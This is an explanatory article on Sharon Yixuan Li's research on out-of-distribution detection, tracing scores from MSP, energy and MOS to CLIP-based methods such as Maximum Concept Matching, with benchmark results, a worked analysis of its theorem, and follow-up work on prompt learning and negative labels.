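# Sharon Yixuan Li's work on out-of-distribution detection with vision-language models

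## Out-of-distribution detection before and after CLIP

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input falls outside a machine-learning model's task. For example, an image classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs outputs two probabilities, one per animal, that add up to 100%. Given a photograph of an aeroplane, it can still only answer "cat" or "dog", and it often does so with high confidence. Cats and dogs are the in-distribution (ID) classes here, and the aeroplane is out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector runs alongside the classifier and rejects the aeroplane so that a person or a fallback system can take over.

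Sharon Yixuan Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who publishes as Yixuan Li, has worked on out-of-distribution detection since at least 2017. She explained her motivation in a 2021 newspaper essay, *Making AI safe and reliable*, writing that AI systems "do not necessarily know what they don't know" and can be very confident about things that look nothing like their training data. Among her examples are an object detector, trained on driving data, that confidently labeled a helicopter and a cow, and a medical system that causes the wrong treatment when it encounters a disease absent from its training set. Li had earlier been a research scientist at Facebook AI, and she writes that working on models with billions of users strengthened her belief that the problem mattered. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Sharon Li* page, she blames the "closed-world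 assumption" that a model will only encounter data from the same distribution as its training data. She told MIT Technology Review for a 2023 profile that she wants a model that can tell when to abstain.

Since 2022, Li's group has built detectors on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. This changed both the methods and what "out-of-distribution" means.

### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors before CLIP worked in much the same way. A researcher trained a classifier for one task, then used its outputs or internal features to compute a score for each new image. Most of the new ideas were about how to compute this score. The detector rejected images that scored below a chosen threshold and passed the rest on to classification.

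The simplest one is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) put forward in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A classifier first produces one raw number per class, a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities, and MSP is the largest of them:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

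Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that this value tends to be higher for correctly classified images than for OOD ones. The tendency is unreliable, partly because MSP depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose the aeroplane produces logits of 2 for cat and −1 for dog, while a real cat produces 9 and 6. The gap is 3 in both cases, so softmax gives both pictures a 95% probability of being a cat, and MSP cannot separate them.

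The energy score, which Li proposed in 2020 with Weitang Liu, Xiaoyun Wang and John Owens, reflects the size of the logits. It is the logarithm of $\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$, which is the negative of the energy, and here it is about 2.05 for the aeroplane and 9.05 for the cat. The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), uses the feature vectors inside the network instead of the logits. It fits a Gaussian to the training vectors of each class and measures how far the new image's vector lies from the nearest Gaussian's centre, allowing for the spread of the vectors. Li's early method, ODIN, which she introduced with Shiyu Liang and R. Srikant in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), uses the softmax, but first divides the logits by a constant called the temperature.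 It also slightly alters the input image.

Researchers compare scores using two measures, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the percentage of OOD images that the threshold accepts when it is set to accept 95% of ID images. With 1,000 pet photographs and 1,000 non-pet images, a threshold that accepts 950 pets and 300 non-pets gives an FPR95 of 30%; lower is better. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image. If three pet images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two non-pet images score 0.7 and 0.3, the pet image scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing would give 50%.

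### The ImageNet benchmark and MOS

Much of this early work used CIFAR, two sets of 32-by-32-pixel images with 10 and 100 classes. Huang and Li (2021) showed in *MOS* that results from small tasks carry over badly to large ones. When they trained classifiers on growing subsets of ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with all 1,000.

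Their paper also supplied the test that most later work uses. ImageNet-1k is the ID set, and the OOD images come from four other collections. Huang and Li took 10,000 images of 110 plants that ImageNet lacks from iNaturalist, a database of species. They took another 10,000 images from each of the scene collections SUN and Places, covering 50 categories in each, and used all 5,640 close-ups of surfaces in Textures. They picked the categories by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet.

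The detector they published alongside it, MOS (Minimum Others Score), breaks the large task into smaller ones. It sorts the 1,000 classes into eight groups such as animals, plants and artefacts, and adds a category called "others" to each. During training, a picture of a dog counts as "dog" in the animal group and as "others" in the remaining seven, so the classifier learns the edge of every group without any outside OOD images. An OOD picture should then get a high probability of "others" everywhere, while an ID picture should get a low one in its own group. The score is the lowest of these probabilities, with the sign flipped so that higher means ID:

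$$S_{\text{MOS}}(x) = -\min_{1 \le k \le K} p^{k}_{\text{others}}(x)$$

The results below are FPR95 percentages. KL matching, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, measures how far an image's class probabilities are from the typical probabilities for each class.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.69 | 79.98 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 |
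| Mahalanobis | 96.34 | 88.43 | 89.75 | 52.23 | 81.69 |
| Energy | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 |
| KL matching | 27.36 | 67.52 | 72.61 | 49.70 | 54.30 |
| MOS | 9.28 | 40.63 | 49.54 | 60.43 | 39.97 |

MOS has clearly the best average results, though KL matching and the Mahalanobis score, which is weak elsewhere, both beat it on Textures. Its average AUROC is 90.11%, but at the usual threshold it still accepts two in five OOD images (last column). Like every other method in the table, it needs labelled training images and a classifier for one specific task, so a user with a different list of classes has to start again.

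### CLIP and the first detectors built on it

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, removed that requirement. It consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector of the same length (512 numbers in a commonly used version). OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images with captions from the internet. The training is contrastive: it pulls each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

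$$s(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

CLIP can then classify cats and dogs without further training. The user writes "This is a photo of a cat" and "This is a photo of a dog", the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and CLIP picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's vector. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. The classifier is still closed-world, however. The aeroplane's vector has to be closer to one of the two sentence vectors, so CLIP on its own labels the aeroplane a cat or a dog, as the old classifier did.

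Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoided this problem by also giving CLIP the names of the unknown classes. Their detector applies a softmax to an image's similarities with both lists of names, then scores the image by the total probability assigned to the ID names. Their main test used CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, which is a near-OOD task because the unknown classes resemble the known ones. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised the AUROC from 69.49% to 94.68%. The best earlier result was about 85%, from a model trained on the ID images. A vision transformer that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 did slightly better than CLIP, at 96.23%. For photographs of house numbers, a far-OOD task, adding the word "number" raised CLIP's AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%.

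The catch is that somebody has to know what the unknowns will be. In a benchmark that is easy; in deployment it is close to assuming the problem away. Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) therefore had a model guess the names. Their detector, ZOC, which they describe in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, adds a text generator to CLIP's image encoder and trains it on a public set of captioned pictures. For each test image the generator proposes words, and ZOC keeps the 35 likeliest at every position in the caption as candidate labels. From there it proceeds much as Fort and colleagues do, with one softmax over known and candidate names together. The OOD score is the share of probability that lands on the candidates:

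$$S(x) = 1 - \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_s} P(y \mid x)$$

where $\mathcal{Y}_s$ is the set of known names. The candidates need not contain the right word. In one example the known classes are six animals and vehicles and the picture shows a boat; "boat" is missing from the generated words, yet related ones draw enough probability away from the known classes for ZOC to reject the image. It can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Pictures of tractors often passed as known because they resembled the known classes "school bus" and "go-kart".

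ZOC averaged an AUROC of 91.0% over five small benchmarks. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on labelled ID images averaged 89.9% and did better than ZOC on CIFAR-100, so Esmaeilpour and colleagues are generous in calling ZOC's lead over all rivals large. Most of the benefit came from CLIP itself, since plain CLIP with MSP, using the known names but no candidates and no further training, averaged 87.3%, level with the best conventional detector in the comparison at 87.0%. ZOC's tests also never had more than 20 known classes, and with hundreds of them a generator may struggle to propose words that the known list does not already cover. In 2022 Li's group dropped candidate names altogether with a detector called Maximum Concept Matching (MCM).

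### A new meaning for "out-of-distribution"

The earlier definition of OOD did not suit CLIP. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, defined an OOD image as one whose label was absent from the training data. Few everyday objects would qualify for a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. A later survey by Miyai, Yang and colleagues, including Li, replaces this definition (*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, 2024; final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025). For detectors built on models like CLIP, it counts an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the class names that the user supplies, regardless of what the pre-training data contained or how well CLIP generalises. This definition comes from the first papers in the area. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with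 Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MCM, had already stated that OOD is relative to the ID classes and not to the pre-training data.

For the old cat-and-dog classifier, the aeroplane was outside both the task and the training data. CLIP's training set almost certainly includes many captioned aeroplanes, so for CLIP the aeroplane is OOD only because the user typed "cat" and "dog". Much of the ImageNet benchmark is like this. Two of the SUN categories that Huang and Li chose are forests and icebergs, which people often photograph and caption. A CLIP detector that does well on this benchmark can therefore separate the things on a list from other things, many of them probably familiar from pre-training. The benchmark does not test whether the detector would notice something new to CLIP.

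The new definition is reasonable for a task such as sorting pet photographs, where a user wants to exclude a picture of an aeroplane whether or not CLIP's training data included aeroplanes. But the unseen disease in Li's 2021 essay illustrates a different problem, in which a model receives a kind of input that its training never covered. Good results under the new definition do not necessarily carry over to that problem.

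The benchmark is easy because most of its OOD images have little in common with ImageNet's classes. Miyai and colleagues ran five zero-shot CLIP detectors on it and got AUROCs between 90.66% and 94.15%. On two newer collections whose classes lie closer to ImageNet's, the same detectors scored between 68.91% and 80.94%.

There is less evidence on images unfamiliar to CLIP, and it is less encouraging. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining CLIP with conventional classifiers, reports that zero-shot CLIP is very poor at near-OOD detection on texture images, which it also classifies with low accuracy. A small conventional network trained on texture images did much better. This is not quite a test of novelty, because the known classes are as unfamiliar to CLIP as the unknown ones. The result is consistent with *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), which compares CLIP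 models trained on different collections. Among models with the same training source, those that classified ID images more accurately were also better at rejecting OOD ones. The choice of training collection mattered more for detection than its size.

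## Maximum Concept Matching: detecting unknown images from class names alone

Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2022, computes an OOD score from a CLIP model and a list of class names, with no further training.

### From class names to a score

As in zero-shot classification, CLIP turns each class name, placed in a short prompt, into a vector. These vectors are the text prototypes, and they stay the same for as long as the list does. For a new image $x$, the detector calculates the cosine similarity $s_i(x)$ between the image's vector and each of the $K$ prototypes. It then divides the similarities by a temperature $\tau$, applies a softmax and keeps the largest value:

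$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

An image that scores at least $\lambda$ passes as ID and gets the name of its closest prototype, and the detector rejects the rest. Ming and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that 95% of ID images pass, which requires a sample of ID images. So only the score is fully zero-shot. Someone with only the class names can rank images from most to least suspicious but has to guess $\lambda$.

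The formula is the same as MSP's, with similarities in place of logits, but the temperature differs. CLIP multiplies its similarities by 100 when it classifies, which is equivalent to $\tau = 0.01$, while Ming and colleagues use $\tau = 1$. A later paper from Li's group, *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023), calls the low-temperature version MSP and uses MS (maximum similarity) to mean the largest $s_i(x)$ without softmax.

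An invented example shows how the three scores differ. Suppose the known classes are cat, dog and rabbit, and CLIP compares these names with three images, one of a cat, one of an aeroplane, and one of a cat and a dog together. The similarities below are in a realistic range, since *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives typical CLIP values of about 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for others.

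| Photograph | Similarities (cat, dog, rabbit) | MS | MCM, τ = 1 | MSP, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.356 | 1.00 |
| Aeroplane | 0.22, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.338 | 0.79 |
| Cat and dog | 0.28, 0.28, 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.344 | 0.50 |

For the cat at $\tau = 1$, the calculation is $e^{0.30} / (e^{0.30} + 2e^{0.20}) = 1.350 / 3.793 = 0.356$. With three classes the largest probability cannot fall below a third, and all three MCM scores lie just above that. Only their order matters, so a threshold of 0.340 still accepts both pet photographs and rejects the aeroplane. At $\tau = 0.01$ no threshold can do this, because the softmax depends almost entirely on the gap between the best match and the next-best matches. The photograph that matches two known classes well therefore scores lower than the one that matches none of them.

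### What the score measures

Adding the same constant $c$ to every similarity leaves the score unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential in the formula by $e^{c/\tau}$, which cancels. An image with similarities 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05 therefore scores 0.356, the same as the cat, even though its best match is weaker than the aeroplane's. MCM measures how far the best match stands out from the other names, regardless of how close that match is in absolute terms.

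De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, call the first quantity sharpness and the second level. They prove that when $\tau$ is much larger than the spread of the similarities,

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K\tau}\left(\max_i s_i(x) - \operatorname{mean}_i s_i(x)\right).$$

For the cat, the maximum minus the mean is $0.30 - 0.233 = 0.067$, and adding a third of that to $1/3$ gives 0.356 again. On their main benchmarks, replacing MCM with "maximum minus mean" changed the FPR95 by less than 0.2 points. The approximation also explains why Ming and colleagues got similar results for every $\tau$ between 0.5 and 100. In that range, raising the temperature brings the scores closer together but hardly changes their order.

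Temperature can still matter, since CLIP's own setting of 0.01 lies far outside the range. Results on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, show how large the errors can be at that setting. De la Jara and colleagues add a correction to several scores, and on CUB-200 it lowers MSP's FPR95 by 74.7 points, so uncorrected MSP must have accepted at least 74.7% of the OOD images. The correction lowers MCM's FPR95 by 22.1 points. A bird that resembles several species probably gets a low probability for each, as with the cat and dog in the table. The best temperature also depends on which other labels are in the softmax. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* adds words unlike any known class and reports the best results at 0.01, and the fine-tuning paper advises tuning $\tau$ on the dataset in use.

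### The theorem on softmax

On conventional classifiers, scores without a softmax, such as the energy score, often do better than MSP. Ming and colleagues argue that CLIP is different because its contrastive training leaves an image's similarities close together, whereas ordinary classifier training pushes the correct logit far above the others. An OOD image in particular has nearly the same similarity to every known name. With many names, the highest of these similarities can be about as large as the highest for an ID image, so MS can fail to separate the two.

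Their theorem makes this precise. Write $\hat{y}$ for the class with the largest similarity and $\hat{y}_2$ for the runner-up. The assumption is that some number $\delta$ exists such that, for every OOD image,

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \left[s_{\hat{y}_2}(x) - s_i(x)\right] < \delta.$$

In words, once the best match is set aside, the remaining similarities lie on average less than $\delta$ below the runner-up. Cosine similarities are bounded, so a large enough $\delta$ always exists, and the assumption only has force when $\delta$ is small. Let $\lambda^{\text{wo}}$ be the threshold for MS, the score without softmax. Theorem 3.1 then states that MCM accepts no larger a share of OOD images than MS does whenever $\tau$ exceeds

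$$T = \frac{K-1}{K - 1/\lambda}\,\bigl(\delta - s_{\hat{y}_2} + \lambda^{\text{wo}}\bigr).$$

The proof follows one OOD image that MCM wrongly accepts. Since its score is above $\lambda$, turning the fraction upside down gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{(s_i - s_{\hat{y}})/\tau} < \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

Because $e^x \geq 1 + x$, the left side is at least $K - \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i (s_{\hat{y}} - s_i)$. Rearranging, the best match must lead the other classes by a total of more than $(K - 1/\lambda)\tau$. By the assumption, less than $(K-1)\delta$ of this total can come from classes trailing the runner-up. The rest has to come from the best match's lead over the runner-up itself, which means that

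$$s_{\hat{y}} > s_{\hat{y}_2} - \delta + \frac{(K - 1/\lambda)\,\tau}{K-1}.$$

If $\tau > T$, the right side is larger than $\lambda^{\text{wo}}$, so the image also passes the plain threshold. In that case, MS lets through every OOD image that MCM lets through.

Ming and colleagues check the condition on a random set of 100 ImageNet classes, with iNaturalist as the OOD images. They use their histograms to estimate $\lambda^{\text{wo}} \approx 0.26$, $\delta \approx 0.03$, $s_{\hat{y}_2} \approx 0.23$ and $\lambda \approx 0.011$, which gives $T \approx 0.65$. They use a temperature of 1, which is above this value, and MCM did have a lower FPR95 than MS, by 22.6 points.

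The check is only approximate, because $T$ depends on $s_{\hat{y}_2}$, the runner-up's similarity, which varies from image to image, and 0.23 is a single representative value. If the runner-up's similarity for an OOD image is 0.19 and everything else is unchanged, $T$ is about 1.09 and the guarantee fails at $\tau = 1$. Rounding matters as well, since a $\lambda$ of 0.0105 would put $T$ near 1.25. Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. The user has to reset $\lambda$ whenever $\tau$ changes, and $\lambda$ moves towards $1/K$ as $\tau$ rises, which shrinks the denominator and raises $T$. At $\tau = 10$ the same estimates put $T$ at about 6, so the condition is met by much the same margin as before. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for softmax to help, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given dataset meets it.

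At $\tau = 1$, softmax shrinks the difference between ID and OOD images, although Ming and colleagues describe it as magnifying that difference. In the example, the cat and the aeroplane are 0.08 apart in similarity but 0.018 apart in MCM. The benefit more plausibly comes from subtracting the mean, which removes whatever raises or lowers an image's similarity to all the names at once.

### Results across datasets

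Ming and colleagues first tested MCM on seven ID datasets, using a CLIP model with a mid-sized image encoder (CLIP-B). Four of the datasets each cover one narrow subject (birds, cars, food or pets), and the other three are ImageNet subsets of 10, 20 and 100 classes. The OOD images are Huang and Li's four collections. The table gives FPR95 percentages averaged over those four collections, with ImageNet-1k added for comparison. Ming and colleagues do not report MS averages for two of the datasets.

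| ID dataset | MCM | MS (no softmax) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Cars | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Oxford-Pet | 1.70 | 0.14 |
| Food-101 | 1.86 | 2.37 |
| CUB-200 | 7.09 | – |
| ImageNet-10 | 0.33 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet-20 | 2.60 | 13.93 |
| ImageNet-100 | 32.58 | – |
| ImageNet-1k | 42.74 | 69.08 |

The near-perfect figures at the top are less impressive than they seem, because telling car models from forests and plants is easy. Softmax makes little difference there and worsens detection on Oxford-Pet, so the theorem's condition must fail for at least some Oxford-Pet images. Softmax helps on the ImageNet sets, whose classes are varied.

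The ImageNet-1k comparison includes detectors trained on ID images. The MSP and energy scores in the next table come from a linear layer that Ming and colleagues trained on CLIP's frozen image features. CLIP-L is a larger version of CLIP.

| Method | Trained on ImageNet-1k? | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, CLIP-B | No | 42.74 | 90.77 |
| MCM, CLIP-L | No | 38.17 | 91.49 |
| MOS | Yes | 39.97 | 90.11 |
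| Fine-tuned ViT-L, after Fort and colleagues | Yes | 43.65 | 88.96 |
| MSP, CLIP-L | Yes | 53.71 | 85.68 |
| Energy, CLIP-B | Yes | 35.92 | 92.26 |
| Energy, CLIP-L | Yes | 29.42 | 93.50 |

MCM with CLIP-L narrowly beats MOS without any training, which was remarkable in 2022. But the paper's claim that MCM outperforms methods that require training is true of only some of them. The energy score beats MCM with either encoder, and the trained layer also classifies more accurately, at 84.12% on CLIP-L against 73.28% for the zero-shot version. A user with labelled images and a fixed list of classes therefore had good reason to train.

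Ming and colleagues tried several variations. Averaging the text vectors of five prompts, such as "a blurry photo of a" and "a photo of many", lowered the FPR95 with CLIP-L from 38.17% to 35.23%, slightly better than with a set of 80 prompts. A CLIP model with a different type of image encoder, a ResNet of similar size to CLIP-B, had an FPR95 of 45.27%. Replacing MCM with the gap between the two highest similarities gave a much worse FPR95 of 89.19%. ImageNet has many near-identical classes, so a clear photograph of one dog breed often matches another breed almost as well.

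For harder tests, they built two small datasets with related classes. ImageNet-10 includes a Swiss mountain dog, a warplane and a container ship, while ImageNet-20 includes a timber wolf, a missile and a sailboat. Each serves as the OOD set for the other. A third test uses Waterbirds, in which bird photographs are pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its OOD images show similar backgrounds without birds, so a detector that relies on the background will mistake them for in-distribution images. The figures are FPR95 percentages.

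| Method | ImageNet-10 as ID | ImageNet-20 as ID | Waterbirds as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 5.00 | 12.91 | 5.87 |
| MSP, fine-tuned CLIP | 9.38 | 12.51 | 39.57 |
| Mahalanobis, CLIP image features | 78.32 | 43.03 | 2.21 |

MCM is the only one of the three that does well throughout, though Mahalanobis is better on Waterbirds and fine-tuned MSP is slightly better on ImageNet-20. Fine-tuning probably hurt performance on Waterbirds because it taught the model to associate birds with their usual backgrounds. The 13.1-point AUROC gain on a hard task that the abstract highlights is MCM's lead over Mahalanobis on ImageNet-10. Its lead over fine-tuned MSP is 0.4 points.

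These tests are also not very hard, with only ten or twenty known classes. *CMOOD* (2024), a paper on photographs with several labels, reports MCM's AUROC on two harder OOD collections as 68.80% for NINCO and 55.83% for SSB-hard, the latter close to the 50% expected from guessing.

De la Jara and colleagues ran the broadest later test, comparing seven detectors on 17 ID datasets and repeating part of the comparison with two other vision-language models. On the ImageNet-1k task of OpenOOD, a benchmark suite that separates near-OOD from far-OOD images, MCM with CLIP-B had an FPR95 of 60.0%. They prefer OpenOOD to Huang and Li's four collections, one of which, Places, contains an image they found to duplicate one in ImageNet. Such overlap can make a detector look worse than it is, since accepting the duplicate counts as an error.

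In their tests on CUB-200, MCM had an FPR95 of 23%, against 2% for MS. Ming and colleagues reported a lower figure for MCM, 7.09%, but used different OOD images. All 200 class names are birds, so a photo of a bird is fairly similar to every one of them, and subtracting the mean similarity removes the evidence that the photo shows a bird. MCM came close to chance on the satellite images of EuroSAT and the line drawings of Quickdraw, because even the ID images do not clearly match any class name. Every detector in the study had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. A good ImageNet score is therefore a poor guide to how MCM will do on another list of classes, and users need to test it on their own task.

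### Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about the task

Yucen Lily Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to scores of this kind in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty shows whether it is unsure which known label to assign, which is a different question from whether the image belongs to any known class. The ICML version, *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025), is aimed at models trained only on the ID classes, as its title indicates. The lead author has no connection with Sharon Li's group.

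A classifier can be uncertain about an image from a known class and confident about one from an unknown class. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, and a classifier is rightly unsure which to name. When Yucen Lily Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet-1k, uncertainty scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers were also as confident about the "striped" images in Textures as about ID images, and detection there was close to random.

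Methods that use a network's features have a similar problem. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell cats from dogs, so the two animals' features overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

This last argument mostly doesn't apply to MCM. CLIP learned from captions about far more than the classes on any user's list, so it probably learned what separates a dog from a cat. The results on satellite images suggest that this advantage is limited to what the pre-training covered.

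The argument about multiple labels holds fully at CLIP's own temperature, where the cat-and-dog photograph scores 0.50 and the aeroplane 0.79. It is much weaker at $\tau = 1$, especially on long lists, because a second good match lowers MCM only by raising the mean similarity. Among 1,000 classes, raising one similarity by 0.1 raises the mean by 0.0001. A related weakness remains at any temperature. *GL-MCM* (2023) points out that MCM uses a single vector for the whole picture, so an unknown object beside a known one weakens the match, and MCM may reject an image that contains an ID class.

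The critique's point about confident mistakes also applies to MCM. A piece of striped cloth may well match "zebra" better than any other ImageNet name, and MCM gives high scores to images that match one name better than the rest. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues did not test MCM, but in the ImageNet-1k experiments it does worst on Textures, with an FPR95 of 57.77% for CLIP-B and 59.88% for the larger CLIP-L.

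They also examined whether scale solves the problem. For twelve models, they trained a linear classifier on features from both ID and OOD images, information that no real detector has, and treated its remaining error as irreducible. Even for the largest model, a DINOv2 pre-trained on 142 million images, this error was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. "Irreducible" is too strong, since a non-linear detector might separate images that a linear one cannot. The best practical method also performed much worse than this classifier.

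Still, they concede that extensive pre-training over many classes generally improves detection. Across 54 models, AUROC was markedly higher for those whose pre-training included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. CLIP's pre-training probably also covered the unknown classes in most benchmarks, but MCM uses only part of what CLIP has learned. CLIP may be able to match the cloth to the word "fabric", but MCM compares the image only with the names on the user's list.

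## Prompt learning, negative labels and image-based prototypes

MCM needs only class names, but many users also have a few labelled images of each class and want to use them to classify more accurately. Yifei Ming and Li took up this case in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, asking whether adapting CLIP with these images damages its OOD detection. A model tuned to sort images into known classes could lose some of what it had learned about everything else.

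### Adapting CLIP with a few labelled images

The methods they compared all leave CLIP's two encoders frozen. CoOp changes the words around a class name. The text encoder normally receives "a photo of a cat" as a sequence of word vectors. CoOp keeps the vector $w_k$ for the class name and replaces the four before it with trainable ones:

$$t_k = [v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, w_k]$$

All classes share these four vectors, which start out as the vectors for "a photo of a". The text encoder turns each $t_k$ into a prototype as usual, and training adjusts the four vectors to make the correct class more probable. The learned vectors need not correspond to real words.

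CoCoOp varies the prompt with the image to avoid overfitting to the few training images. A small extra network converts the image's vector into a vector $m(x)$, which CoCoOp adds to each of the four trained prompt vectors.

Tip-Adapter needs no training. It stores the vectors of the labelled images and compares each new image with both these vectors and the class names. A stored image at cosine similarity $s$ contributes $e^{-\beta(1-s)}$, so with $\beta = 5$ a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.61 and a similarity of 0.6 contributes 0.14. Tip-Adapter averages these contributions within each class to get $\tilde{s}_k(x)$ and adds them to the text similarity, giving $\alpha\,\tilde{s}_k(x) + s_k(x)$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the images. A variant, Tip-Adapter-F, trains the stored vectors.

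### Detection after fine-tuning

Ming and Li used 16 labelled images per class from each of five ID datasets: Caltech-101 (a varied set of objects), Food-101, Stanford-Cars, Oxford-Pets and ImageNet-1k. The OOD images came from Huang and Li's four collections. The table gives average FPR95 percentages on Caltech-101 for the three scores, and classification accuracy.

| Method | MSP | MS | MCM | Accuracy |
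|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 17.88 | 37.96 | 15.28 | 92.90 |
| Tip-Adapter | 16.15 | 13.86 | 6.19 | 95.01 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 20.05 | 14.78 | 6.07 | 95.66 |
| CoOp | 26.66 | 8.35 | 6.41 | 95.30 |
| CoCoOp | 19.13 | 5.94 | 5.02 | 95.00 |

With MCM, every method cuts the error by more than half. But with MSP, all three methods that involve training do worse than untuned CLIP. So fine-tuning can worsen detection if the user relies on the classifier's ordinary confidence, probably because training pushes the highest probability towards 1 and some of this confidence carries over to OOD images.

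On ImageNet-1k, CoOp with MCM had an FPR95 of 37.74%, against 42.74% for zero-shot MCM with the same encoder. Zero-shot MCM with the larger CLIP-L had 38.17%, so training on 16,000 labelled images lowered the FPR95 about as much as switching to the larger model.

To explain the gains, Ming and Li measured the angle between each image and its nearest prototype. On Caltech-101, CoOp and CoCoOp made this angle smaller for ID images and larger for OOD images, by a few degrees. Since the image encoder is frozen, only the prototypes move. A few degrees matter because CLIP's similarities cover a narrow range. For example, a rise from 0.25 to 0.30 corresponds to a drop from 75.5° to 72.5°.

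Fine-tuning could barely improve results on Stanford-Cars and Oxford-Pets, because untuned CLIP with MS already had an FPR95 of 0.07% on both. MCM isn't always the best score. On Caltech-101 with a ResNet-50 image encoder, CoOp had a slightly lower FPR95 with MS (12.65%) than with MCM (14.67%), although with a ResNet-101 MCM was far better (8.54% against 26.93%). Results were also much weaker on ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. CoOp with MCM accepted 61.50% of them as in-distribution. The evidence that fine-tuning helps comes mostly from OOD images that don't look much like the known classes.

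CoOp trains only on whole pictures of known classes, while LoCoOp also uses their backgrounds. It takes CLIP's vectors for small regions of each training picture and pushes the prompts away from regions unrelated to the class, such as the grass behind a dog. With 16 images per class on ImageNet-1k, *LoCoOp* (2023) reports an FPR95 of 33.98% with MCM and 28.66% with GL-MCM, which adds a score for image regions to MCM. LoCoOp is slightly less accurate than CoOp in this setting, since grass helps identify a dog. With one image per class, LoCoOp is more accurate because even a single picture supplies many background regions to learn from.

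### Negative labels

NegLabel, the method in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, needs no images. It searches WordNet, a large lexical database, for words unlike every ID class name and adds thousands of them to the softmax. MCM divides the largest class term by the sum over the class names. NegLabel divides the sum of all $K$ class terms by a total that also includes the $M$ negative labels, whose similarities to the image are $\tilde{s}_m(x)$:

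$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau} + \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{s}_m(x)/\tau}}$$

This is Fort and colleagues' score with many unrelated words in place of the true names of the unknown classes. In the earlier example with cat, dog and rabbit, the aeroplane's similarities were 0.22, 0.20 and 0.20. If one negative label is "aircraft", with a similarity of 0.28, the aeroplane's score at $\tau = 0.01$ falls to 0.003. The photograph of a cat and a dog together now scores close to 1, because NegLabel adds up the known classes instead of taking the largest. The low temperature is necessary because at $\tau = 1$ a good match counts for little more than a bad one, so ten thousand negative labels would outweigh three class names whatever the picture showed.

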